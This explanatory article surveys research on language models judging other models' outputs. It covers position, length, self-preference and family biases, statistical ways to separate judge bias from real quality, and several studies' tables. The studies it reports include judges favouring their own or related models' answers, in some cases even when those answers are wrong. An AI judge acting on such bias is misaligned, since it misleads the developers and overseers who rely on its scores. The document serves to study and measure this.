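# Cross-model evaluation: how the choice of judge model changes measured bias

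## What does it mean for one model to judge another?

LLM-as-a-judge means using a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT or Claude, to grade text written by a language model. The model that scores or compares the text is the judge, and the model that wrote it is the executor. The judge and executor are different models in cross-model evaluation and the same model in self-evaluation.

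*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) includes an example of one model judging two others. A user asks what happens when the Federal Reserve buys bonds in the secondary market, then asks for three examples of how this affects daily life. LLaMA-13B gives "increasing the money supply" as all three examples, with small additions. Vicuna-13B writes a short paragraph each on interest rates, inflation and employment. GPT-4, the judge, reads the conversation and both answers and chooses Vicuna's, explaining that it is relevant, accurate and more detailed, while LLaMA's is repetitive and lacks clear examples.

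Most readers would pick the same winner as GPT-4, but the first paragraph of Vicuna's answer has a basic economic mistake. Vicuna wrote that the Fed's bond purchases may raise the interest on mortgages and car loans, when such purchases normally lower interest rates. GPT-4 had no correct answer to compare against, and it called Vicuna's well-organised answer accurate.

Developers accept this risk because the alternatives are worse or more expensive. Human ratings are slow and costly, and Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) argue in *JudgeBench* that crowdworkers short of time cannot reliably check a hard proof or a piece of code. Older automatic measures such as BLEU and ROUGE count the words that an answer shares with a reference text, which helps little when a question has many good answers. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about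 as often as people agreed with each other, and a model judge also writes out its reasons. Model judges have since spread well beyond leaderboards. The survey by Li, Jiang and colleagues (2024), *From Generation to Judgment*, covers judges that filter training data, supply the reward signal in training and choose an agent's next step.

Much of the field's vocabulary comes from the 2023 paper. It tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1, so its numbers are outdated as evidence about the judges in use today.

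### Scoring one answer or choosing between two

In the first common format, the judge sees a single answer and gives it a number. *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Dou and colleagues, 2025) uses a typical prompt, which describes what each score from 1 to 5 means and asks for written feedback followed by a whole-number score. In the other format, pairwise comparison, the judge sees two answers to the same question and names the better one or declares a tie. Either format can include a reference solution, which helps a lot in mathematics. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 grade answers to ten maths questions, with the answers shown in both orders. It marked a wrong answer as correct in 14 of 20 trials with the plain prompt and in 3 of 20 when given a reference solution.

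The format of a judgment determines which errors can affect it. A score on a numerical scale reflects the judge's severity, meaning how harshly it scores all executors. On one test set, Li and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V3 gave the top mark to more than half of all answers, while Mistral-Small tended towards 4. In *Re-Search* (2026), three models scored the same executors, and Gemma-4-31B rated every one about 1.2 points higher than the other two judges did. Scores from different judges are therefore not directly comparable, and a developer who changes the judge between two rounds of testing may mistake a difference in severity for progress.

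Pairwise comparison largely avoids the effect of a judge's leniency, because a judge can't favor both answers in a pair. But it requires more judgments, since ten executors make 45 pairs and the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of executors. The judge also has to read one answer before the other, and the order affects its verdict.

### The named biases

Calling a verdict biased requires a reference score to compare it with. This is the score taken as correct, and it can come from human experts, a checkable answer or a panel of judges.

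Position bias is a judge's tendency to favour an answer because of its place in the prompt rather than its quality. In *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026), judges from four open-weight model families compared every pair of answers in both orders, and the winner changed with the order in 55.4% of cases. Choosing at random would change the winner only half the time, so noise alone cannot produce that figure.

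Length bias (Zheng and colleagues call it verbosity bias) is a preference for the longer answer beyond what its content deserves. Longer answers are often better, so *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of judges, measures only how much more a judge prefers length than human raters do. In a cruder 2023 experiment, Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers that contained a numbered list and padded each with a reworded copy of the same list. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 each preferred the padded version in 21 cases, and GPT-4 did in two.

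Self-preference is a judge's tendency to score its own outputs higher than their quality warrants. It is hard to identify because, as *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) points out, a judge may prefer its own text simply because that text is better. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 gave itself a win rate 10% higher than human raters did, and Claude-v1 gave itself one 25% higher, but they did not call this a bias because they had so little data. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), which had more data, eight models ranked one another's answers to medical questions. On average, a judge ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other judges did.

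Family preference is a judge's tendency to favour outputs from its own model family. Awuni and colleagues separate it from self-preference by never showing a judge its own text. All four model families they tested still received more support from the related judge than from the others, by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points. Not every judge favours its own family. In *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Gemma and LLaMA judges were slightly more lenient towards their own families, while a Qwen judge was slightly harsher towards its own.

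### What "a different model" can mean

Two models can differ in architecture, in family or in lineage, and the phrase "a different model" runs these together.

Architecture in the strict sense is the network's design, including how many layers it has, how they connect, and whether every piece of text passes through the whole network or only a few of its many specialised parts (a mixture-of-experts design). A model family is a set of models from one developer that share a design and much of their training, such as the large and small versions of Llama 3.1. Lineage is what a model inherited through training, including text that other models generated. Models from different families can share lineage even if their names don't show it.

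In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) deliberately trained models from one family on answers by models from other families. They trained three copies each of Mistral-7B and Qwen-2.5-14B on answers to 30,000 prompts, using answers by GPT-4o for one copy, Gemini-1.5-flash for another and LLaMA-3.3-70B for the third. A Mistral model trained on GPT-4o's answers still has Mistral's architecture and belongs to the Mistral family, so anyone who checked only the names would call GPT-4o an outside judge for it.

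The three teachers then judged contests between the copies. For each copy, Li and colleagues computed how far its win rate under its own teacher exceeded its average win rate under the two teachers in the contest. The excess averaged 23.6% for the Mistral copies and 27.9% for the Qwen copies when GPT-4o was paired with Gemini, but it was close to zero (−0.1% and 1.7%) when GPT-4o was paired with LLaMA-3.3. So a judge can strongly favor the copy it taught, though this does not happen with every pair of teachers. The team had to start from the pre-trained versions of both students because the chat versions might already have been trained on text from other models, and few developers publish enough about their training data for an outsider to rule that out.

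Some evaluators now check family and lineage separately. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026), a trial of an AI dental hygiene coach, used a Qwen judge and a Granite judge that had family ties to the models under test. A third judge, Claude Sonnet 5.5, was connected to those models only through the training data. Gemma and GPT-6.1 Sol had neither connection and served as controls.

Papers often write "architecture" when "family" would be the accurate word for what they vary. *Multimodal Evaluator Preference Collapse* (Liu, 2026), in which GPT-4o judges DeepSeek in a feedback loop, attributes the drift in its results to "cross-model evaluator architecture". But the experiments replace one whole judge model with another, so training data, tuning and developer change along with the network. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) groups judges by provider on one leaderboard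 and by architecture on another, and models that share either label tend to have much else in common. A test of architecture would need two networks of different design with the same training data and tuning.

### What "stronger" can mean

People usually choose a judge that is stronger than the model they want to grade, which Li, Dou and colleagues describe as a consensus in the field. A judge can be stronger in at least three senses. It may be better at the task itself, its verdicts may match the reference score more often, or it may rank higher on general benchmarks, the public test sets of knowledge, mathematics and code that developers use to advertise their models. Only agreement with the reference score measures how well a model judges, but benchmark rank is the one anybody can look up.

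Tan and colleagues compared how well four models from 2024 solved hard questions with how well they judged answers to them. They used JudgeBench, a set of 350 pairs of answers in which one answer is right and the other wrong. For most of the models, the two overall scores were close. GPT-4o, for example, solved 54.6% of the questions and judged 56.6% of the pairs correctly. The two scores differed more within individual subjects.

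| Model | Coding, solves (%) | Coding, judges (%) | Maths, solves (%) | Maths, judges (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 73.8 | 59.5 | 58.9 | 75.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88.1 | 64.3 | 60.7 | 66.1 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 66.7 | 50.0 | 63.3 | 69.6 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 64.3 | 26.2 | 37.5 | 64.3 |

Every model was better at writing code than at judging it, but in mathematics every model was better at judging. The samples are small (42 coding pairs and 56 mathematics pairs), and judging is scored strictly, with a verdict counted as wrong if it changes when the two answers swap places. A judge that guessed at random each time would score 25% under this rule, about what Gemini 1.5 Pro scored on code.

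*Do Before You Judge* (2025) found on several datasets that models that are better at solving problems tend to be better at judging whether answers are correct. But a strong solver can still misjudge a particular answer. Zheng and colleagues describe an elementary maths problem that GPT-4 solved when asked directly but misgraded when shown two executors' answers, which misled it.

Studies disagree on whether a model's performance on general benchmarks predicts how well it judges. In *Debatable Intelligence* (2025), Qwen models with 7 and 14 billion parameters judged debate speeches better than GPT-4o, a considerably stronger model. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) found no consistent predictor of which models judge safety well; GPT-oss-20b behaved safely itself but was bad at judging safety in other models. By contrast, *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) reports a correlation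 of 0.96 between 12 models' results on a general leaderboard and their judging accuracy (1 would be a perfect straight line). The correlation is 0.89 without three models whose versions on the leaderboard differ from the ones tested.

These results may conflict less than they seem to, because the tests measure different things. Two of the three judging tests behind the high correlation, JudgeBench and LLMBar, use pairs in which one answer is objectively better, while the debate and safety studies measure agreement with people. General ability plausibly helps more when there is a correct answer to find. In any case, none of the three meanings of "stronger" covers bias. A judge could be right more often than other judges while its remaining errors all favour the same executor.

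### Two intuitions about an outside judge

A developer can have a model grade itself or use a different model as the judge. A common intuition is that a different model is neutral because it isn't grading its own output. *Epistemic Policy Divergence in Multi-Turn LLM Contamination* (2026) chose DeepSeek V4 Pro to judge 22,500 conversation turns partly for its "third-party neutrality", which the paper says avoids self-preference. Li, Dou and colleagues also chose judges that had written none of the answers being evaluated.

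The opposite intuition is that an outside judge imposes its own preferences unchecked. Liu hypothesizes that a model grading its own work has some tolerance for the different ways it might have answered, whereas GPT-4o is unrelated to DeepSeek and "applies its preferences without reservation".

A judge's "stake" in a text here means how closely the text resembles the judge's own writing, since a model gains nothing when another model from its family wins. Awuni and colleagues found that text from a judge's own family was about twice as predictable to the judge, token by token (a token is a word or part of one), as text from other families. Resemblance comes in degrees, so an outside judge may still be more familiar with one unrelated model's writing than with another's.

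If an outside judge is neutral, replacing a model's self-evaluation with that judge's should remove the model's unearned advantage and leave the order of the other executors mostly unchanged. If the judge's own preferences have the larger effect, the replacement should change every executor's score according to how well its style suits the new judge. For example, a judge that favors numbered steps will score them higher whichever model wrote them.

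## How can a judge's bias be told apart from a real difference in quality?

Replacing one judge with another changes the scores, but the new scores alone do not show how much of the change is bias. The new judge may be harsher with everyone, it may favour one executor, or it may detect a real difference that the old judge missed. A standard way to keep these possibilities apart is to treat each score as a sum:

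score = overall mean + executor quality + judge severity + pair-specific bias + noise

In symbols, the score that judge j gives executor m is S(j, m) = μ + q(m) + s(j) + b(j, m) + e.

The overall mean μ is the average of all scores in the evaluation. Executor quality q(m) is how far executor m's answers really lie above or below that average. Severity s(j) is negative for a harsh judge. The pair-specific bias b(j, m) is the remaining effect specific to judge j scoring executor m, and includes both self-preference and family preference. Noise e varies from answer to answer and, unlike the other terms, averages out over enough answers.

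Suppose the overall mean is 3.5 on a five-point scale, and one executor's answers are 0.2 better than average. The judge scoring them marks every executor down by 0.3 but favours this one by 0.1. The executor's score is 3.5 + 0.2 − 0.3 + 0.1 = 3.5, so it looks average even though its answers are better than average.

### Why one judge is not enough

When one judge scores executors A and B on the same tasks, its severity affects both scores equally and disappears from the difference:

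S(j, A) − S(j, B) = [q(A) − q(B)] + [b(j, A) − b(j, B)]

When a judge scores two executors, the observed gap between them is the sum of the difference in their quality and the difference in the judge's bias towards them. If executor A leads by 0.30, A may be better by 0.30 and the judge fair, or the two may be equally good and the judge biased towards A by 0.30. Running more tasks reduces the noise but doesn't separate quality from bias. Adding executors doesn't separate them either, because each one adds one score but two unknowns, its quality and the judge's bias towards it.

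Now suppose A is truly better than B by 0.20. If the judge also favours A by 0.20, the measured gap is 0.40, twice the real difference. If it favours B by 0.20 instead, the measured gap is zero and the bias hides the real difference. A bias of 0.30 towards B would put B, the worse executor, ahead by 0.10.

A judge's bias is harder to notice when it masks a real difference in quality than when it places the judge far above its competitors. A judge that gives its own mediocre answers the same scores as better ones looks fair.

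### Two models that judge each other

A second judge helps, particularly if the two judges are also the two executors. Let models A and B each score both models' answers. Judge A sees this gap between them:

S(A, A) − S(A, B) = [q(A) − q(B)] + [b(A, A) − b(A, B)]

Judge B sees this one:

S(B, A) − S(B, B) = [q(A) − q(B)] + [b(B, A) − b(B, B)]

Each judge's severity has already cancelled within its own line. Both lines contain the same gap in quality, so subtracting judge B's line from judge A's removes that too:

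contrast = [b(A, A) − b(A, B)] + [b(B, B) − b(B, A)]

The first bracket is how much judge A favours its own answers over B's, and the second is how much judge B favours its own over A's. The contrast is therefore the sum of the two self-preferences, because differences in answer quality and judge severity cancel out.

When two models each score their own and the other's outputs, the four scores can show the sum of the two self-preferences but not how much each model contributes. Estimating the overall mean, the gap in quality and the difference in the judges' severity takes three of the four numbers, which leaves one number for two self-preferences. Larger crossed panels provide more comparisons, but they still can't distinguish a preference shared by all the judges from a real difference in quality.

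Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025) published scores of this kind in *OPOR-Bench*. They had five models write reports on 463 crises, such as floods and industrial accidents, from news articles and social media posts. Each model wrote its reports both in a single pass and section by section. Two of the five models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, then scored the reports from 1 to 5 on 15 criteria. The following means are for the two judges' own reports, averaged over both ways of writing.

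| Judge | Reports by DeepSeek-V3 | Reports by GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V3's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 4.00 | 3.94 | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o | 3.63 | 3.61 | 0.02 |

Both judges scored DeepSeek-V3's reports higher, but DeepSeek-V3 gave its own reports a slightly larger lead, 0.06 compared with 0.02 from the other judge. The contrast between these leads is 0.04, though rounding could move it by up to 0.02 either way because the published means have only two decimals. Nearly all of the contrast comes from the reports written section by section, where it is 0.07, compared with 0.01 for the single-pass reports.

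The two self-preferences add up to only about 0.04 on a five-point scale, but the table can't show how much of that comes from each judge. If DeepSeek-V3's reports were truly better by 0.02, GPT-4o would be unbiased and the whole 0.04 would come from DeepSeek-V3. If they were better by 0.06, it would all come from GPT-4o. If they were better by 0.20, DeepSeek-V3 would be underrating its own reports by 0.14 and GPT-4o would be overrating its own by 0.18. All three possibilities fit the table exactly. The last seems far-fetched for two judges that agree so closely, but only an outside measure of the reports' quality could rule it out.

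Yu and colleagues measured self-preference by comparing each judge's average score for its own reports with its average for the other models' reports. The difference was +0.03 for DeepSeek-V3 and −0.02 for GPT-4o, and they took this as confirmation that both judges are highly objective. But each comparison uses a single judge, so it can't separate bias from quality, and the result depends on which other models are in the test. According to the published means, DeepSeek-V3 scored its own reports about 0.02 above the average of the other four models. If Llama-3.3-70B, the weakest of the five, is left out, the same scores put DeepSeek-V3's own reports about 0.04 below the average of the other three.

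Changing the judge moved the scores far more than self-preference did. Yu and colleagues report an average of 4.02 from DeepSeek-V3 and 3.62 from GPT-4o for identical reports (the means in their table average 3.98 and 3.63). That difference of 0.35 to 0.40 is about ten times the self-preference contrast. It is also larger than the gap between the best and worst executors under GPT-4o, which gave Gemini 2.5 Pro an average of 3.71 and Llama-3.3-70B 3.52. DeepSeek-V3 gave the Llama reports 3.80, so a team that had DeepSeek-V3 grade Llama and GPT-4o grade Gemini would conclude that the worst of the five executors had beaten the best. Having one judge grade all five prevents this error, and both judges ranked the executors in the same order.

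One judge's severity relative to another can vary between sections of a report. On the single-pass reports, DeepSeek-V3 scored the event summaries 0.57 higher than GPT-4o did, but scored the titles slightly lower. This variation doesn't affect the contrast, provided that the shift in each section is the same for both executors.

Three human experts scored 500 of the reports, and GPT-4o's scores were closer to theirs than DeepSeek-V3's were. The average difference over the 15 criteria was 0.53 points for GPT-4o and about 0.88 for DeepSeek-V3. The experts' average score for each executor would also show the true gap between DeepSeek-V3's reports and GPT-4o's, and therefore how much of the 0.04 is due to each judge.

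### Human scores as the reference

Checkable answers are the cleanest reference, but most of the text that people want judged has none. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, used human ratings instead and built them into a regression, a statistical method that estimates how much each of several factors contributes to an outcome. Their equation is close to the sum at the start of this section:

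judge's score = constant + judge's severity + sensitivity × human score + self-bias + family bias + constant for the criterion + noise

The human score stands in for the answer's true quality, which is unknown. Self-bias applies only when the judge wrote the answer, and family bias only when another model from its family did. Sensitivity is how much the judge's score rises for each one-point rise in the human score, and it accounts for judges that use less of the scale than people do. In the team's illustration, a judge with a sensitivity of 0.8 and a self-bias of 0.25 scores two answers, one its own and one by another model. Humans give both answers 0.5. The judge gives the other model's answer 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40 and its own answer 0.40 + 0.25 = 0.65.

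Spiliopoulou and colleagues also simulated this judge with a fixed self-bias, varying only the quality of its answers. When its answers were worse than the other models', the bias masked part of the gap and made the average scores misleadingly close. When its answers were better, the bias amplified the gap, and the difference in scores was much larger than the bias itself.

For the real data, nine models from the GPT, Claude, Llama and Mistral families answered 596 prompts, and the same nine models judged all 5,364 answers on six criteria, including helpfulness, completeness and correctness. Three trained annotators rated every answer on the same criteria, and their average was the reference score.

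The GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored their own answers higher than the human ratings warranted. Claude v2 and Claude 3 Sonnet showed almost no self-bias, and Llama 3 8B scored its own answers too low, especially on faithfulness to the source text. Claude and GPT judges also favoured answers from other models in their own family, while Llama and Mistral judges did not. The effects were small, around 0.02, but most average scores lay between 0.90 and 1.0, so a bias of that size matters. It alone could explain a 0.02 gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, whichever scored higher.

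These estimates are reliable only if the human ratings are. All three annotators gave the same rating 81% of the time, but most answers were good and received high ratings, so much of that agreement would arise by chance. Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when raters agree perfectly, averaged only 0.28.

Noise in the human ratings widens the margin of error and can also make real quality look like bias. Suppose a judge's own answers are truly better by 0.20, and the judge tracks quality perfectly and without bias. If the noise halves the judge's estimated sensitivity to quality, the regression attributes only 0.10 of the lead to quality and the other 0.10 to self-bias. Spiliopoulou and colleagues acknowledge that variable human ratings can inflate their figures.

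They also have to assume that people and judges share every other bias. If a judge likes long answers more than people do and its own answers are short, that preference will offset its self-preference, and the regression may not detect the self-preference. The team tested this case by adding answer length to the equation, and the estimates hardly moved. The estimates also changed little when the team replaced the human ratings with ratings by models from an uninvolved family. When the team removed the weakest models, self-bias shrank slightly but remained significant for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The direction of the bias in those two judges therefore looks solid, but its exact size is less certain, and all the judgments date from November 2024.

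### A panel of models as the reference

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, replaced the human raters with three "gold" judges: GPT-4o-mini, Gemini-1.5-Flash and DeepSeek-V3. Two models each answered 500 prompts, and then both models and the gold judges chose the better answer to each prompt. They had the two models judge each pair in both orders and averaged the probabilities the models assigned to each answer. Their DBG score is the share of comparisons in which a model prefers its own answer minus the share in which the gold judges prefer that model's answer.

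The DBG score is based on the assumption that a judge picks its own answer with probability σ(δ + b). Here δ is the true gap in quality, b is the judge's bias towards itself, and σ is the logistic function, which converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1. An unbiased judge would pick the same answer with probability σ(δ). The score is the average of σ(δ + b) − σ(δ) over all prompts.

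In one of their pairings, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct gave itself 52.3% of the wins against Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, the Llama model gave Qwen 50.0%, and the gold judges, used as the reference, gave Qwen 54.5%. Compared with the gold judges, Qwen underrated itself by 2.2 points and Llama overrated itself by 4.5. The difference between those two errors is the 2.3-point gap between the models' ratings of Qwen, which would naturally be read as Qwen slightly favouring itself if there were no reference.

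With only 500 prompts, the sampling error in a win rate near 50% is about 2.2 points, so Qwen's apparent tendency to underrate its own answers may be due to chance. Still, the example shows that a small contrast can hide a larger bias in the model that nobody suspected.

Other DBG scores range widely. When the pre-trained Llama-3.1-70B and Llama-3.1-8B judged contests between themselves, the 70B model scored 0.4 points and the 8B model scored 21.6. Against Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct scored 2.6 and a reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 scored 4.8. The tiny Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct scored 41.7.

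The largest of these scores may have little to do with self-preference. A judge that cannot tell good answers from bad ones and guesses will award itself half the wins. If the gold judges give it 8%, its DBG score is 42 points even though it does not favour its own answers. Qwen2.5-0.5B was competing with a model 140 times its size, so guessing could produce a score very close to the one that Chen and colleagues report. The regression in *Play Favorites* avoids this problem because a guessing judge gets a sensitivity near zero and its guesses do not count as self-bias.

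Strong models have the reverse problem. The gold judges gave the reasoning model QwQ-32B 92.4% of the wins against Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, and QwQ gave itself 93.0%. Its DBG score is 0.6 points, and the highest possible score was 7.6 because a win rate can't exceed 100%. Well before that limit, the logistic function reduces how much a given bias adds to the score. A bias of b = 0.4 adds about 10 points to a win rate of 50%, but only about 1.5 points to a win rate of 95%. DBG scores from pairs with different gaps in quality are therefore not on the same scale.

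The method also works only if the gold judges' own biases are small or cancel out. Chen and colleagues compared their panel with human annotators on 100 prompts. The humans gave Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct 63% of the wins over the 8B version, the panel gave it 66%, and the two chose the same answer in 74 cases. That is decent agreement on a pair that is fairly easy to tell apart, but a three-point error in the reference is as large as several of the DBG scores reported for large models. The team also tried to keep the gold judges unrelated to the models under test, but one judge, Gemini, and one tested model, Gemma-2-9B, both came from Google.

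To find the source of the preference, Chen and colleagues also had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite both models' answers in one common style, and they removed DeepSeek-V3 from the gold panel for this test. When both sets of answers were in an "attractive" style, the DBG score of the pre-trained Llama-3.1-8B fell from 18.7 to 7.2 points, and that of the 70B version fell from 3.3 to 1.4. Part of the apparent self-preference thus seems to be a preference for a certain writing style. If readers also value that style, part of the preference reflects a real difference in quality.

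### Comparing answers of equal quality

A third approach is to match answers for quality before showing them to the judge being tested. For *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) collected answers to 100 prompts from each of 20 models. Two benchmark judges, GPT-5-Chat-Latest and Gemini-2.5-Pro, scored all 2,000 answers from 0 to 10 in steps of 0.25. Yang and colleagues treated two answers to the same prompt as equally good if their average scores differed by no more than 0.25.

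Each of the 20 models then compared its own answers with equally good answers by other models. It judged every pair twice, once in each order, and its own answer counted as the winner only if the model chose it both times. For the baseline, the team took pairs in which neither answer was the judge's own, designated one answer in each pair, and counted how often the judge chose it in both orders. Self-preference is the rate at which a judge chose its own answers in both orders, minus the baseline rate.

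The team also checked whether each model could judge at all by testing it on 100 easy pairs, in which the benchmark judges had scored one answer at least 2.5 points above the other. A model had to choose correctly on at least 80% of them to pass, and seven of the 20 models failed. The table below shows five of the 20, with self-preference calculated from unrounded figures.

| Judge | Own answer wins | Baseline | Self-preference | Correct on easy pairs |
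|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat-Flash-Chat | 0.741 | 0.434 | +0.307 | 87% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.566 | 0.341 | +0.226 | 82% |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 0.395 | 0.371 | +0.024 | 82% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.007 | 0.007 | −0.001 | 51% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.193 | 0.422 | −0.229 | 84% |

Llama-3.2-3B has the self-preference closest to zero, but it is useless as a judge. It rarely chose the same answer when the order was swapped, and it did no better than chance on the easy pairs. DeepSeek-V3-0324 has a similar self-preference but passed the capability check, so its score is evidence of neutrality.

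This method is appealing because it is cheap. The benchmark scores cost $77.81, against an estimated $5,000 to $7,500 for human ratings of the same answers. But the method still relies on a reference score, which comes from two models whose scores for the same answer differed by 0.54 points on average, more than twice the margin for calling two answers equal. When three human experts grouped 1,000 of the answers by quality, their groups agreed with the benchmark scores on whether two answers were equal in 79.8% of pairs. That is respectable given that the cases were chosen to be difficult, but many of the "equal" pairs must still contain a better answer.

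Those leftover differences need not be random. Suppose a generally strong executor and a generally weak one receive the same benchmark score for a prompt. Since the scores contain errors, the benchmark judges are more likely to have underrated the strong executor's answer. A strong model that correctly prefers its own answer in such pairs will appear biased, while a weak model that correctly prefers the other answer will appear biased against itself. This effect could enlarge the positive figures, but it can't fully explain the results, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 writes high-quality answers and still has the most negative result of all 20.

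A similar problem arises when a benchmark judge is related to a model being tested. Yang and colleagues intended to exclude the benchmark judges' families from the test, but they included two Gemma models while Gemini supplied half of each benchmark score. If Gemini overrates Gemma's answers, those answers are paired with ones that are actually better, and the self-preference measured for the two Gemma models (0.152 and 0.181) would be too low.

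Yang and colleagues also claim that subtracting the baseline removes a judge's general tastes, for example for length or style, but their definitions do not support this. The baseline counts every outside pair twice, once with each answer as the designated one. If the judge picks the same answer in both orders, exactly one of the two entries counts as a win, whatever the judge's reason. The baseline is therefore always half the rate of consistent verdicts. Subtracting it corrects for a judge that is swayed by the order of the answers, but if a judge prefers numbered lists and also writes them, that taste counts in full as self-preference. This may be acceptable to someone choosing a judge, since the unearned advantage is real whatever causes it, but the figure is not evidence that a model recognises its own work.

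The figures by task type need more caution than the overall figures. Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking's self-preference in text generation is 0.86 in one table and 0.336 in another. Its overall self-preference is 0.124, lower than any figure reported for the three task types that make up 86% of the prompts.

The overall results also show that a judge's model line is a poor guide to how much it favours itself. DeepSeek-V3.2 and DeepSeek-V3-0324 performed equally well on the easy pairs, but the newer version favoured itself strongly and the older one barely at all. Claude 3.5 Sonnet overrated its own answers in the regression by Spiliopoulou and colleagues, whereas Claude Sonnet 4.5 underrated its own in these results. The two studies also used different methods and prompts, so the reversal may not reflect a change in Claude. A developer who wants to correct for self-preference would have to measure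 it in the exact version they use as a judge, on the kind of answers it will judge.

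## Is a stronger judge a less biased one?

A developer who has no time to measure a judge's self-preference may choose the strongest model available. This reduces some biases, but a strong judge can still prefer its own wrong answers. If the executor is about as good as the judge, correcting the judge's scores also takes more human work than many developers expect.

### Deserved and harmful self-preference

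Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, used tasks with checkable answers to separate a model's deserved preference for its own answers from bias. (They are not the team behind the DBG score.) Their eleven judges were Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. Each judge compared its own answers with those of the same seven opponents, from Llama-3.2-1B to GPT-4o.

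The tasks were 500 mathematics problems, 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the knowledge test MMLU, and Python programming problems. The team checked the programming solutions by running them. The judge saw each pair of answers in both orders and replied with a single label for the first answer, the second answer or a tie. If it named a different winner each time, the team recorded a tie.

Two of their measures use only the pairs in which exactly one answer is right:

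legitimate share = own right answers chosen ÷ all own answers chosen

harmful rate = own wrong answers chosen ÷ pairs in which only the opponent was right

As in *Do Before You Judge*, models that were better at a task were also better at judging it, with correlations of 0.80 in mathematics, 0.71 on facts and 0.90 in code. The better models also chose their own answers more often, and these choices were mostly justified. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B chose its own answer in 55.2% of all comparisons, and its legitimate share was 97.3%.

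However, a high legitimate share is weak evidence of judging skill. Suppose a judge is right and its opponent wrong in 90 pairs, and the reverse is true in 10. If the judge chose its own answer every time without reading anything, its legitimate share would be 90% and its harmful rate 100%. Several of the seven opponents were small models that Qwen2.5-72B easily outperformed, which raises its average legitimate share. Against GPT-4o, its share was 87.2% in mathematics, 45.0% on facts and 40.0% in code. So when it preferred its own code to GPT-4o's and only one of the two programs worked, the working program was usually GPT-4o's.

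The harmful rate is the better measure of bias. The table shows it for seven of the eleven judges, averaged over the opponents.

| Judge | Mathematics (%) | Facts (%) | Code (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 32.7 | 30.1 | 44.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 29.5 | 48.1 | 65.4 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 34.3 | 73.4 | 44.1 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 57.5 | 53.7 | 46.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 56.9 | 63.6 | 47.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 71.0 | 76.0 | 50.2 |
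| Qwen2.5-72B | 86.2 | 73.5 | 62.7 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that stronger models show more harmful self-preference on the questions they get wrong. The results on factual questions support this fairly well for Llama and Qwen. In mathematics, the rate of harmful self-preference rises with model size for Qwen but hardly changes for Llama. In code, the largest Llama judge has about the same rate as the smallest.

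The most striking figure, 86.2% for Qwen2.5-72B in mathematics, is also less reliable than it looks. It is the unweighted average of seven rates, five of which are 100%. A strong model is seldom wrong where a weak one is right, so rates against weak models can rest on very few problems. Against Mistral-7B, the judge chose itself on 432 of the 500 problems, and 99.1% of those choices were legitimate, so the 100% harmful rate comes from at most four problems. Against GPT-4o, the rate was 53.3%. The published tables are not fully consistent either. Against Phi-3.5 in mathematics, they give Qwen2.5-72B a harmful rate of 100%, which requires at least one harmful choice, and a legitimate share of 100%, which allows none.

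A judge can have a high harmful rate without favouring its own writing. A model that makes a mistake when solving a problem may make the same mistake when checking a solution, and would then approve the wrong answer whichever model wrote it. Strong models solve the easy problems, so the ones they miss may be those on which they are firmly mistaken. An experimenter could test this by having another model write out the same wrong answer and seeing whether the judge still chose it, but Chen and colleagues only compared each judge's own answers with its opponents' answers.

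For someone choosing a judge, the number of harmful verdicts matters as much as the rate. Suppose that on 200 of 1,000 questions, a weak judge's own answer is wrong and its opponent's is right. If the judge chooses its own answer on 35% of those questions, it gives 70 harmful verdicts. A strong judge might face only 40 such questions but choose its own answer on 80% of them, which makes 32 harmful verdicts. The strong judge does less harm overall, but it favors its own answer at a higher rate when that answer is wrong.

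### Reasoning before the verdict

The judges in that table gave their verdicts without writing anything first. For five of the eleven models, Chen and colleagues also let them reason step by step before deciding. In a third condition, they used versions of the same five base models that developers had trained on long reasoning by DeepSeek-R1. The harmful rates for the two largest of the five were as follows.

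| Judge and task | Verdict only (%) | Short reasoning (%) | R1-trained version (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, mathematics | 71.0 | 56.2 | 34.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, facts | 76.0 | 57.1 | 55.9 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, code | 50.2 | 30.1 | 5.4 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, mathematics | 34.3 | 21.2 | 17.6 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, facts | 73.4 | 68.5 | 61.9 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, code | 44.1 | 34.8 | 8.6 |

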